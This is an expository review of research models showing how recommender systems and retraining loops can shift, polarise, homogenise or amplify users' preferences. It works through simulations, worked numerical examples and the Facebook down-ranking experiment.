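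Repeated ratings of the same item would be more informative than an average. When an app varies its recommendations, ratings may rise because it is choosing better items, which is preference discovery. But if Ana's rating of the same item rises, the app's choices cannot explain the change. Either her taste has changed or she has learned something new about the item.

### Local groups instead of two poles

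Suppose the catalogue has items at 0°, 60°, 120° and 180° on a half circle, and the app shows each user the nearest one. That item stays the nearest as the user moves towards it, so the app keeps showing it. The table follows three pairs of users over five showings with η = 0.5. The two users in each pair start 20° apart. For comparison with shared content, the last column shows what would have happened if everyone had seen the item at 0°.

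| Starting positions | Nearest items | Gap after five personalised showings | Gap after five showings of the 0° item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50° and 70° | 60° for both | under 3° | 11° |
| 80° and 100° | 60° and 120° | 55° | 106° |
| 20° and 40° | 0° and 60° | 55° | 4° |

The users at 50° and 70° become almost identical. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse, in which the users around an item converge on it and lose their variety. It is a local effect, whereas polarisation concerns the whole population.

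With personalised content, the users at 80° and 100° receive different items and move apart until they are 60° from each other, the distance between their items. The shared message would eventually have left them at opposite poles, 180° apart.

However, personalisation sometimes drives users apart more than a shared broadcast would. The users at 20° and 40° both like the item at 0°, so broadcasting it to both would bring them together. The personalised app separates them because they lie on either side of 30°, the halfway point between two items. A shared message has only one dividing line, at 90° from the message, while a personalised catalogue has one between every two neighbouring items. Small differences between two people grow wherever one of these lines runs between them.

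Shared content splits an audience in two because everyone reacts to the same thing. In Dean and Morgenstern's account, personalised recommendations give users different items to react to, so each user converges on what they consume and the population need not gather at two poles. The number of groups then depends on the catalogue. If it has only one item, everyone receives the same content and two poles form again. With the four items above, there are at most four groups, and some users must move as much as 30°. With an item every 10°, nobody on the half circle would move more than 5°, and most of the original variety would remain.

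If everyone likes at least one item, the number of different final tastes cannot exceed the number of items, so it shrinks when there are fewer items than users. Dean and Morgenstern suggest that the final tastes will then vary less than the original ones, but this is not guaranteed. For example, ten users crowded between 80° and 100° would end up in two groups 60° apart, a wider spread than they began with. Dean and Morgenstern took mode collapse as a reason to look for a different goal, keeping preferences stationary.

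### Leading people one at a time

Personalisation also removes a limit on persuasion. In the model of Hązła and colleagues, an advertiser who sends everyone the same messages can never win over both of two people with exactly opposite opinions, but can do so by sending each person separate messages, even though opinions update by the same rule.

Suppose Ben's tastes lie at 170° and the app is designed to make him like the item at 0°. Showing him that item straight away would push his tastes to 180°. Instead, the app shows him the item at 120° five times, then the one at 60° five times, then the one at 0° ten times. With η = 0.5, his tastes end up about 5° from an item he would have strongly disliked at the start. He already likes the item he sees at every step, so his ratings stay positive.

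Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, find a similar advantage in a model with different psychological assumptions. Each person's opinion lies between −1 and 1 and moves towards a mixture of their neighbours' opinions and their reaction to the recommendation. This reaction is strong when the recommendation is close to the person's opinion and fades to neutral as the distance grows, but it never turns into repulsion. The recommender's objective is to move everyone's opinion to 1.

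A broadcast can fail here if the opinion it recommends is too extreme, which in Grünter and colleagues' example means above 0.78. In their equations, a broadcast at 0.7 moves an initially neutral audience to 0.7, but a broadcast at 0.9 leaves the same audience at about 0.05. If the recommender instead gives each person the recommendation that moves them furthest, everyone reaches the target from any starting point. In both models, personalised persuasion is therefore stronger than a broadcast and does not require showing people anything they reject.

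### When the catalogue moves as well

The items in Dean and Morgenstern's model never change, but on most platforms people make the content, and they watch what succeeds. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) use a more general form of the same rule for users and also let creators shift towards the users who liked their work and away from those who disliked it.

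Adding a little random content to a personalised feed, a common way to increase variety, can undo the protection that a varied catalogue gives. Lin and colleagues proved that if every creator always has at least some small fixed chance of reaching every user, the system almost always ends in one cluster or two opposite ones, whatever the number of attributes. Random content is enough to meet this condition. Each user may get a different random item, but the creators all respond to overlapping audiences and drift together. The proof assumes that neither users nor creators change too quickly, and it doesn't establish how long the process takes.

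Narrower personalisation counters polarisation among creators. If the system shows each user only the k closest of n creators, as many as n/k separate clusters can remain stable. In simulations with 50 creators, 100 users and ten attributes, Lin and colleagues measured polarisation as the average absolute affinity between creators, where 1 means that every pair is identical or opposite. After 1,000 steps, the score was 1.00 when users could be shown any of the 50 creators, 0.50 when they could be shown only the closest ten, and 0.27 when they could be shown only the closest one. Fifty creators pointing in random directions would also score about 0.27.

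Each user's own recommendations had almost none of this variety, because each person saw a single kind of content. The platform as a whole can therefore stay diverse while every feed becomes uniform. In simulations that started from MovieLens data, less targeted recommendations also polarised the system faster, though users' reactions were still generated by the update rule rather than observed in real people.

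### How far the results carry over

Dean and Morgenstern assume that the recommender knows every item's vector exactly. Real systems estimate item and user vectors from the same behaviour, so an error in one can distort the other. Dean and Morgenstern also assume that the user sees one item at a time and consumes every item shown. On a real feed, Ana picks from several items and ignores most of them, which gives her some control over how her preferences change.

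As in the shared-content model, only the content changes users' tastes, so they stay the same when the app recommends nothing. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) consider both a pull towards whatever the person sees and a steady pull back towards a baseline taste. If the app repeats one item, the two pulls balance at a point between the baseline and the item. With the strengths from one of their simulations, 0.1 for the item and 0.01 for the baseline, that point is ten elevenths of the way from the baseline to the item. With equal strengths it is halfway, and users shown the same item would keep half of the differences between their baseline tastes.

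Curmei and colleagues also argue that a model in which people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time is unlikely to match real observations. Users in Dean and Morgenstern's model end up doing this. The objection is a strong one to the model's end state, but a weaker one to the direction in which preferences move. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which ratings of a product's shape rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with each additional exposure. They also cite experiments in which people tired of songs and pictures within minutes, which the affinity-driven update doesn't allow for.

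The speed is equally uncertain, because Dean and Morgenstern do not estimate η from data. The examples use 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple. If η were 0.01, the changes in the table would take about 200 showings per user instead of five.

A deeper difficulty is that the model uses affinity to represent how much Ana likes an item, what the app observes, and what moves her tastes. Someone who watches an infuriating video to the end gives the app a high score without liking it. The model can't represent that person or predict whether her tastes would follow her enjoyment or her viewing. Dean and Morgenstern suggest separating behaviour from preference in future work. For now, their results describe people whose viewing reflects how much they like each item.

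## Recommenders that learn while the user's tastes drift

Dean and Morgenstern's app tests a user for a while, settles on an item and then stops learning. A real platform keeps retraining on new clicks, so its estimate of a user's tastes and the tastes themselves can keep changing in response to each other. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes research that covers both changes together as limited but growing fast. The main models differ in what causes the user's tastes to change and in what, if anything, limits that change.

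### One reader and two kinds of headline

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, follow one person who reads about a single issue on a news site. Her opinion lies between −1 and 1, and every article takes one of the two extreme positions, p = −1 or p = 1. Each headline changes her opinion o to

o(t+1) = α·o₀ + β·o(t) + γ·p(t).

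Here o₀ is her fixed prejudice, which is also her starting opinion. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1 and set how much the prejudice, the current opinion and the new headline count.

In this model, a headline pulls every reader towards its position, including those who disagree with it or don't click on it. A reader's bias affects only whether she clicks, which she does with probability (1 + o·p)/2, where o is her opinion and p is the headline's position. If Ana's opinion is 0.3, she clicks on 65% of favourable headlines and 35% of unfavourable ones. Rossi and colleagues separated clicking from persuasion so that any long-run bias in her opinion must come from the recommendations.

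The site starts by showing one article from each side, and it keeps track of the share of clicks each side gets. After that, it shows an article from the more successful side with probability 1 − ε and one from the other side with probability ε. Showing the less successful side is exploration, which means recommending an item to gather information even though another item is likely to do better.

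In simulations, readers typically ended up with a steady majority of headlines from one side. If that side is the favourable one, the average headline is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε, and the reader's opinion settles, on average, at

[α·o₀ + γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ).

This is a weighted average of her prejudice and her reading. The weight β has dropped out because it affects only how quickly she gets there. For a reader who receives mostly unfavourable headlines, the plus sign becomes a minus. Subtracting one result from the other gives the long-run gap between the two readers:

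2γ/(α + γ) × (1 − 2ε).

With α = γ and ε = 0.05, the gap is 0.9, nearly half the length of the scale. The gap does not depend on the prejudice, so two people who began with the same opinion can end up this far apart. Ana, with a prejudice of 0.3, settles at about 0.6 if she gets mostly favourable headlines and at about −0.3 if she gets mostly unfavourable ones.

Chance clicks at the start can decide which of these happens. Rossi and colleagues argue that both outcomes are possible for anyone whose prejudice is less than (γ/α)(1 − 2ε) from zero. If the prejudice and the headline have equal weight, that range is −0.9 to 0.9. If the prejudice has twice the weight of the headline, the range shrinks to −0.45 to 0.45, and their simulations agreed closely with that prediction.

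Suppose Ana has ended up on the unfavourable side. The site gets clicks on 63.5% of its headlines, whereas it would have got 77% on the favourable side. Exploration does not reveal the mistake, because Ana's opinion is now −0.3 and she clicks on favourable headlines only 35% of the time. The site correctly learns that unfavourable headlines do better with Ana as she is now, but not that it would have got more clicks if she had ended up on the favourable side.

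### The price of more randomness

More exploration weakens the effect on opinion but also reduces clicks. For example, if the site picks headlines at random for a neutral reader (o₀ = 0) with α = γ, her opinion averages 0 and she clicks on half of them. With ε = 0.05, her opinion moves 0.45 to one side and her click rate rises to 70%. The rate rises only because her opinion moves, since a reader who stays at 0 clicks on half of whatever she sees. Raising ε to 0.275 halves the shift in her opinion, but her click rate drops to 55%, a quarter of the earlier gain over random headlines.

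Rossi and colleagues measure the shift against random recommendations, which also shift opinions. An even mix of headlines would move Ana from 0.3 to an average of 0.15, because the mix pulls her towards the middle while her prejudice pulls her back. Random content closes the gap between the two possible Anas, but neither returns to her original opinion.

All of these results come from arithmetic and simulation, with weights that nobody has estimated from real readers. The model also covers only one person and leaves out friends and other sources of news.

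### Interests that grow without limit

Ana's fixed prejudice limits how far she can drift from where she began. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) study users who have no such prejudice. They give the user an interest score for each item, which can be any positive or negative number, and treat the items as unrelated.

They call the user's interests degenerate if the distance between the present scores and the original ones grows without limit. The definition has two versions:

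- Under weak degeneracy, the distance exceeds every limit sooner or later, though it may shrink again in between.
- Under strong degeneracy, the distance eventually exceeds every limit for good.

For an item that the system keeps showing, weak degeneracy requires only a level of interest above which each showing has some chance of raising interest and below which each showing has some chance of lowering it, plus a technical condition on continuity. A score that rises by one when a coin lands heads and falls by one when it lands tails meets these conditions, even though it keeps returning to its starting value. Strong degeneracy, which matches the worry about runaway tastes, also requires that steps have a maximum size and that, once interest is very high or very low, the average step moves away from the middle by at least some fixed amount.

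In the simulations, the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ is the user's interest score for the item. It is 50% at a score of 0 and 99.3% at a score of 5. As scores grow toward positive or negative infinity, the chance of a click approaches 100% for some items and 0% for others.

Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items for 5,000 steps, with five items shown at each step. A click changed the user's interest in an item by δ, and ignoring the item changed it by −δ. Each item had its own δ, chosen at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A negative δ means that a click lowers interest, as with something people tire of. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item runs to an extreme, but when δ is negative, as it is for about half the items, the average step moves interest back towards zero, so the condition for strong degeneracy fails. Interest in those items would stay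 near zero for any practical length of time.

They compared five recommenders. From the fastest degeneration to the slowest, these were:

1. an "optimal oracle", which knows each item's δ and shows the five largest;
2. an "oracle", which knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the five highest;
3. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item from the evidence so far and shows the items with the highest draws;
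4. upper confidence bound, or UCB, which tries every new item first and gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown;
5. random selection.

With every recommender except random selection, both the feed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items. The oracle, which makes no prediction errors, shifted the user's interests faster than the two algorithms that had to learn from clicks, so better predictions do not prevent drift in this model.

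### Why randomness and new items slow the process

Random selection slows the drift by showing each item less often. With five places and 100 items, each item appears about once in 20 steps, or 250 times in the whole run. Interest in it can therefore move by about 2.5 at most, compared with 50 for an item that appears at every step. The drift is still in the same direction, and given enough time the user's interests move just as far.

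Smaller amounts of randomness can have the opposite effect. When Jiang and colleagues added noise to the oracle's rankings, degeneration sped up, and it slowed again only as they increased the noise. Without noise, the oracle keeps showing the items the user liked best at the start, even if interest in them grows slowly. Noise occasionally brings in an item whose appeal grows faster, and that item then climbs the ranking and stays there.

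The only sure protection is to limit how often the user sees each item. This requires the supply of items to grow at least in proportion to the number of recommendations, since otherwise the average number of times each item is shown must keep rising. Jiang and colleagues tested this over 10,000 steps. With one new item for every recommendation, random selection, UCB and Thompson sampling all stopped the drift. When the supply grew more slowly, with the square root of time, random selection and UCB still roughly contained the drift, but Thompson sampling did not. The two oracles degenerated at every growth rate because they kept showing the same top-ranked items instead of the new ones.

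Whether a real platform has a growing pool depends on what counts as an item. Jiang and colleagues let an item represent a category, such as a genre or topic. Thousands of new woodworking videos a day would then count as one item. If Ana is interested in woodworking in general, those videos would not slow the drift in her interest. The remedy would require a steady supply of new subjects.

### Drift inside matrix factorisation

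Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues' model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a user's reaction to one item to predict their reaction to similar ones. Their own model is a matrix factorisation system in which an item's score is the inner product of its fixed vector and the user's embedding. The system converts the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item, and it is more likely to recommend items with higher scores. After each reaction, it adjusts the user's embedding to reduce its prediction error.

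The user's real chance of liking an item is always more extreme than the prediction. Suppose an item has a score of 0.5, so the system predicts a 62% chance that Ana will like it. If her sensitivity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the real chance is 79%. The system raises the score to correct its low prediction, but the real chance then rises above the new prediction too. For items with negative scores, the same process pushes the score down. The gap between the real chance and the prediction is largest for moderate scores and shrinks for firm tastes. At a score of 2, the prediction is 88.1% and the real chance is 88.6%.

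Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this feedback loop amplifies preferences under two mild conditions. The system must begin with a non-zero estimate of the user, and the items must differ enough that no attribute or combination of attributes is missing from the catalogue. Each update then lengthens the user's embedding on average, whatever the learning rate. The embedding stays unchanged only at zero, which represents a user with no preferences, and any departure from zero grows.

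A longer embedding makes scores more extreme overall, but not necessarily for every item. If the catalogue has only as many items as attributes and the attributes are uncorrelated, every score moves away from zero. The paper claims the same for larger catalogues with uncorrelated attributes, but there promoting one item can push another item's score back through zero. For realistic catalogues, the evidence comes from simulations that started from film ratings on MovieLens and song ratings on Yahoo. In these simulations, the predicted chance that a user would like an item rose towards 1 for items with positive scores and fell towards 0 for the rest. Recommendations also concentrated on the 5% of items most similar to the user's initial embedding.

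Another simulation modelled a user inclined to like a rare kind of problematic content, which made up between 0.1% and 1% of the catalogue. The user's chance of seeing this content kept rising however rare it was, because ordinary items with similar attributes led the recommender to it. Removing most of this content from a platform would therefore not stop the system from recommending the rest to an interested user.

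The proposed remedy is to make the system learn more slowly, for example by cutting the learning rate every 20 rounds. In the simulations, this slowed the growth of the embedding and kept the recommendations more varied. The theorem applies at any learning rate, so slower learning delays amplification but doesn't reverse it.

A more fundamental reason to doubt the remedy is that the model calculates Ana's real tastes from the system's estimate of her. If the estimate stopped changing, her tastes would too, so a slower system makes for a steadier user almost by definition. A user whose tastes respond to what she watches would not get this protection from a system that learned slowly and kept showing her the same videos.

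### The Facebook experiment

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a live test on a Facebook video recommender. They studied videos with borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed but some people might find objectionable after repeated exposure. The team used a classifier to identify users for whom such videos averaged more than 25% of what they saw in a week. For about 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied each borderline video's score by 0.1, which pushed it far down the ranking. A control group of the same size kept the ordinary ranking.

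The two groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at first, but over the three weeks the treated group saw progressively less of it than the control group. The treated group also interacted up to 2% more with content overall, through likes, comments and similar actions. Facebook's own summary, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), interprets this rise as an improvement in users' experience.

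The experiment shows that a platform can cut heavy exposure to one kind of content without losing engagement, at least for three weeks. It is weaker evidence for the theory. The team tested down-ranking instead of the paper's main remedy, changing the learning rate, because it considered that infeasible in a production system. It also didn't measure what users wanted before or after the experiment.

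The rise in engagement fits the theory rather badly. A user whose taste for borderline videos had been amplified would like nearly all of them, so hiding them should reduce engagement. One explanation for the rise is that the system had overestimated these users' interest and showed them more of these videos than they wanted. Another is that people watch such videos but seldom like or comment on them in public, so almost any replacement would draw more reactions. Neither explanation requires anyone's tastes to have changed. The difference in exposure could also widen without a change in taste, because a system that shows fewer borderline videos collects less evidence that the user wants them.

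### An estimate that comes true

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025), a dynamical-systems analysis first posted in 2024, models a recommender that wrongly treats users' tastes as fixed. Like basic matrix factorisation, the recommender fits one vector to all the reactions it has ever recorded. Each recommendation actually moves the user's preference vector a fraction of the way towards the recommended item, whether or not the user likes it. That fraction falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, like Dean and Morgenstern's shrinking step size.

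The false assumption does little harm to the system's accuracy. Whenever this process settles for a single user, the system's estimate equals the user's tastes, and both equal the average of the items the system recommends. As with Dean and Morgenstern's app, the estimate is accurate because the user's tastes have shifted to match the recommendations.

Where the user's tastes end up depends on a parameter, a, that sets how strongly the system favours its best guesses. At a = 0 the system recommends at random, and at very high values it almost always recommends the top item. Lankireddy and colleagues proved that if a is low enough, the user's tastes end up at the same point wherever they started. If a is high, there can be several end points close to particular items, and the user's initial tastes affect which one she reaches.

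One example has three items, at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and three users with different initial tastes. With a = 7, all three users converged on the same point. With a = 8, they ended up at different points. The theorem guarantees a single end point for this catalogue only when a is below 1, so its bound is very conservative. Exploration in this model prevents the users from splitting into groups by making them all alike. Under purely random recommendations, everyone's tastes end up at the average of the whole catalogue, regardless of what they liked at first.

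How fast the system learns relative to the user's changing tastes matters much less. In one example, when the user's tastes changed a thousand times faster relative to the system's estimate, the user took a different path but reached the same end point. The slower learning that Kalimeris and colleagues propose would not have helped this user.

When a system serves several users, it can also fail to distinguish an occasional visitor from someone with similar recorded attributes, and the visitor's tastes can come to match that person's. In a further simulation, user 3 had recorded attributes almost identical to user 1's. When user 3 made only 2% of the visits, the system gave both the same kind of recommendations, and their tastes became the same. The system learned to tell them apart when user 3 made 49% of the visits, and they ended up with different tastes.

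### What holds the user back

The table sets the four models side by side.

| Model | What moves the user | What limits the movement | Effect of more random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | Every headline shown, clicked or not | A fixed prejudice | A smaller gap between the two sides, with opinions nearer the middle |
| Jiang and colleagues | The user's own clicks and refusals | Nothing, if clicks reinforce interest | Slower drift, except that a little noise can speed it up |
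| Kalimeris and colleagues | The system's estimate of the user | A push that fades as tastes become firm | A more varied feed, with slower growth of the embedding in film and song data but faster growth in artificial data |
| Lankireddy and colleagues | Every item shown | Steps that shrink over time | One end point for everybody |

Exploration has a different effect in each row, so "add some randomness" is poor general advice. Exploration slows drift when only repetition causes drift. If every item shown shifts the user's taste toward itself, random content shifts it toward the average item. Whether any of the user's original taste survives then depends on an anchor, such as the prejudice in Rossi and colleagues' model. The models assume the anchor's strength or absence without measuring it.

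Users might also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who can click less as they drift from their original opinion. One simulated user starts at −1 while the platform keeps recommending content at +1. She drifts furthest if she clicks at a constant rate. If she clicks less and less, she returns to −1 but in the long run gets no benefit from the platform. She does best with an adaptive policy that lets her opinion drift but brings it back to within 0.1 of −1 by the end of each period. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to people in a social network. This defence assumes that people notice how far they have drifted and that content they don't open doesn't affect them. It would fail in Rossi and colleagues' model, where seeing a headline is enough to shift a user's opinion.

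Friends are another possible restraint. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) proves that, if no user switches creators, opinions settle at values that depend on both social ties and recommended content. The stronger one influence is, the weaker the other. Opinions also spread between groups through ties between people who follow different creators, which a model of a single user cannot show.

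A recommender could instead account for its own influence when it plans. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) builds on Rossi and colleagues' work and treats recommendations as a way to steer a network of people towards an objective. It finds that this design is safe only when the problem meets a positivity condition. Otherwise, the optimal recommendations may leave opinions unstable, or no optimal recommendations may exist.

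Most of these models also take the content as given. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), a generative model produces the content and is repeatedly retrained, while the user's preference vector drifts towards the features of its output. An equilibrium in this setup consists of a model and a preference vector that leave each other unchanged.

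## Simulated users whose tastes stay fixed, or who get bored

Feeds can narrow and users can grow more alike without anyone's tastes changing. Simulations that hold tastes fixed help show which effects need an affinity-driven update, where users come to like content more if they already like it, and which would appear anyway. Other simulations let tastes change by a different rule, and the choice of rule greatly affects the outcome.

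### Growing alike through retraining alone

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose enjoyment of each item was fixed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user consumed one item per step, without repeats. Users judged fairly accurately how much they would enjoy an item, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. They would pick the tenth item over the first only if they expected to enjoy it about six times as much.

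In one version, the system trained once, after 50 steps, and used that model for the next 50 steps. In the other, it first trained after 10 steps and then retrained at every step.

The researchers measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that either has consumed. If Ana and Ben have each watched 50 videos, with 20 in common, the index is 20/80, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared each pair's index with the same pair's index under an ideal recommender, which ranked items by true enjoyment.

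When the recommender was trained only once, users briefly became a little too similar, then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When it was retrained repeatedly, every recommender except random selection pushed similarity above the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with matrix factorisation, a popularity list, and systems based on item attributes or friends' choices.

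This happens because the system is retrained on choices that its own recommendations influenced. Suppose it puts the same video at the top of Ana's list and Ben's, and both pick it, partly because of its position. The retrained model counts the two picks as signs of shared taste, so it gives them more videos in common. Users who got less enjoyment than they would have from the ideal system were generally also those who had become too similar to their nearest neighbour. In a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues, reweighting the training data to account for what the system had promoted could raise enjoyment and reduce the excess similarity at once.

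Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, compared how far men's and women's profiles shifted. They started from a million MovieLens ratings, a quarter of them by women, and ran three recommenders for 20 rounds. In each round, simulated users picked a film from their recommendations and the system added it to their profile. The mix of genres in women's profiles moved further from its starting point than the mix in men's. It approached the original mix of the whole population, which men's ratings dominated, and the difference between the two groups shrank sharply.

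Mansoury and colleagues stress that the recorded profiles changed, not the users' real tastes. Their simulated users hardly have tastes, because the chance of picking a film depends only on its place in the list. Their profiles therefore have to drift towards whatever the system recommends. The result shows how a majority's data can overwrite a minority's record, but real women might have ignored many of the films the system recommended.

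### More variety with more recommendations, less variety over time

More recent simulations use real purchase and listening histories and retrain the recommender every month. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), 2,191 Amazon customers shop for two simulated years. They shop on the same days and buy the same number of items as in the real data, but the simulation determines which items. Each purchase comes from the recommender's list of 20 with a probability called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the customer chooses from a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are ones the customer has often bought, and 20% are unfamiliar ones picked at random.

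These customers have habits instead of a preference vector. The rule for independent choices stays the same, but its inputs change each month as purchases accumulate. Within the set, an item's appeal depends on its popularity, a bonus for rarity, and chance, so personal taste enters only through the customer's past purchases.

Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a customer has bought every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 when a few items out of many make up most of the purchases. Ana's coefficient is 0.47 if she has bought coffee eight times and tea and honey once each, and 0.07 if she has bought them four, three and three times. The same calculation on all customers' purchases combined measures collective diversity.

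As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, the average individual coefficient at the end of the two years fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the recommender, so each customer's purchases became more even. Collective purchases usually became more concentrated, but homogenisation depended on the algorithm. At the extreme, LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between customers and products, ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, and the average similarity between customers rose by 110%. With NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation and the most accurate system tested, similarity fell by 33% and collective diversity was about the same at full adoption as at no adoption.

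*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) added music data from Last.fm, with 366 listeners and 9,254 artists, and tested eight recommenders. Comparing adoption rates at the end of the run gave similar results. The gain in individual diversity was mild for Amazon and large for Last.fm. Collective concentration changed little for music but rose in the Amazon data, under one recommender from a coefficient of 0.71 to 0.95. With that recommender, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%.

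The team then followed each simulation month by month, and individual diversity fell throughout, at every adoption rate and on both datasets. Invented numbers show how both findings can be true:

| Individual Gini coefficient (higher means less even) | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Users adopt few recommendations | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Users adopt most recommendations | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the last month, users who adopt more recommendations have more even consumption than those who adopt fewer, but both groups' consumption is less even than at the start. A study that compares the two groups on a single date would miss this decline. In 2025, Barlacchi and colleagues concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity, but in 2026 they called that increase illusory.

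The decline in diversity over time is weaker evidence against recommenders than it seems, because it also occurred among simulated users with an adoption rate of zero, who never took a recommendation. The recommender therefore can't be the only cause. One likely cause is the habit rule, which keeps offering people what they have already bought most.

The measure itself may be another. Barlacchi and colleagues define it over a user's consumption history, and a longer history can raise the coefficient even if habits stay the same. Suppose Ana buys coffee and one product she has never bought before every week. Her coefficient is 0 after one week, 0.17 after two and 0.41 after ten. The coefficient also ignores the number of different items, so someone who has bought only coffee scores 0, the same as someone who has bought ten different things once each. For one recommender on Last.fm, the researchers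 attribute the apparent gain in diversity to listeners spreading their plays more evenly over familiar artists.

The comparison between adoption rates is more reliable because every run is the same length, but its baseline is an artificial shopper who ignores price and brand. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) used a different simulation and found a different effect on individuals. In their simulation, recommenders based on past behaviour mainly changed how much users differed from one another and had little effect on the variety of what each user consumed.

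### Three other rules for changing tastes

The affinity-driven update is only one possible rule for how tastes might change. Curmei and colleagues turned three effects from psychology into formulas. In each, p is the user's preference vector, q is the vector of the item shown, and η is the step size. The user's rating is the inner product of p and q, plus random error.

**Mere exposure** is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar:

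p(t+1) = p(t) + η[q − p(t)].

The user moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the item, whether or not they like it.

**Operant conditioning** is learning from rewards and punishments. Here the reward is a pleasant surprise, meaning an item that the user rates above the average of their past ratings:

p(t+1) = p(t) + η|s|[±q − p(t)], with s = (2/π) arctan(rating − past average).

The sign is plus after a good surprise, which moves the user towards the item, and minus after a bad one, which moves them towards its opposite. The past average can give recent ratings more weight. (The paper prints the difference inside the arctan the other way round, which contradicts its own description, and omits the factor 2/π that keeps s between −1 and 1.)

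**Hedonic adaptation** is the return of satisfaction to a usual level after a change. With p* as the baseline taste,

p(t+1) = p(t) + η[p* − p(t)].

The item doesn't appear in this formula, so the user returns to baseline at the same speed whatever the app shows.

Suppose woodworking is the only attribute and every video has q = 1, so Ana's rating normally equals her taste for the genre. Her taste starts at 0.2, with η = 0.5 and a baseline of 0.1. For operant conditioning, she expects 0 from the first video and compares each later one with the plain average of her earlier ratings. The sixth video is a dud, which she rates 0.5 below her taste.

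| Videos shown | Mere exposure | Operant conditioning | Hedonic adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 6 (the dud) | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

Ana ends up in the same place under mere exposure as under the affinity-driven update, because she starts out liking woodworking a little. If she started at −0.2, mere exposure would still bring her to 0.96 after five videos, but the affinity-driven update would push her the other way. So the affinity-driven update isn't needed to predict that a user converges on a repeated item. Likewise, in Curmei and colleagues' simulations of mere exposure, a system that always showed the item with the highest predicted rating ended up repeating one item, and the user converged on it.

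The operant conditioning column shows the effect of a single bad video. Ana's expectations are an average over everything so far, so they fall more slowly than her taste, and ordinary videos now disappoint her. Each disappointment lowers her taste again. Curmei and colleagues ran longer simulations in which the user's taste faded almost to nothing, expectations eventually fell too, and a pleasant surprise from another kind of content started a new enthusiasm. They know of no such cycles in the psychological literature and suggest that the formula may need changing. They also acknowledge that operant conditioning describes behaviour, mostly in animals, and that applying it to preferences is an extra assumption.

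Curmei and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of the diversity scores that simulations report. They designed a recommender for users who follow the mere exposure rule. It shows only content in the direction the user's tastes have recently been moving. It achieved higher ratings and more varied consumption than a standard recommender, but it was designed to do so by moving the user's tastes around the catalogue, which Curmei and colleagues consider arguably undesirable. For users with fixed tastes, no recommender can beat the standard one on both scores.

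### Boredom corrects the loop

Hedonic adaptation is easy to confuse with boredom, but boredom depends on what a person has seen and wears off when they see something else. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model this as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options and observes the reward only for the one it picks. Each item has its own level of satiation, s, which changes by

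s(t+1) = k[s(t) + u(t)],

where u(t) is 1 if the app showed the item at step t and 0 if it didn't, and k is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. The user's enjoyment of the item is b − λs, where b is the enjoyment when fresh and λ is how strongly satiation reduces it. The full model adds random noise.

Suppose b = 1, λ = 1 and k = 0.5, and five woodworking items in a row count as repeats of one item. Ana's enjoyment of them is then 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06. A sixth would score 0.03 if it came immediately, 0.52 if the app showed her something else for one step first, and 0.88 after three such steps.

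Suppose the app can also show cookery, with b = 0.8 and the same k and λ, and always picks whichever topic she would enjoy more at that moment. It shows woodworking (enjoyment 1), then cookery (0.8), then woodworking again (0.75), and keeps alternating. Her enjoyment over six steps adds up to about 4.3, compared with 2.0 for woodworking alone. Showing an item makes it a stronger candidate for the next step under the affinity-driven update but a weaker one under boredom, so here the loop corrects itself while b stays fixed.

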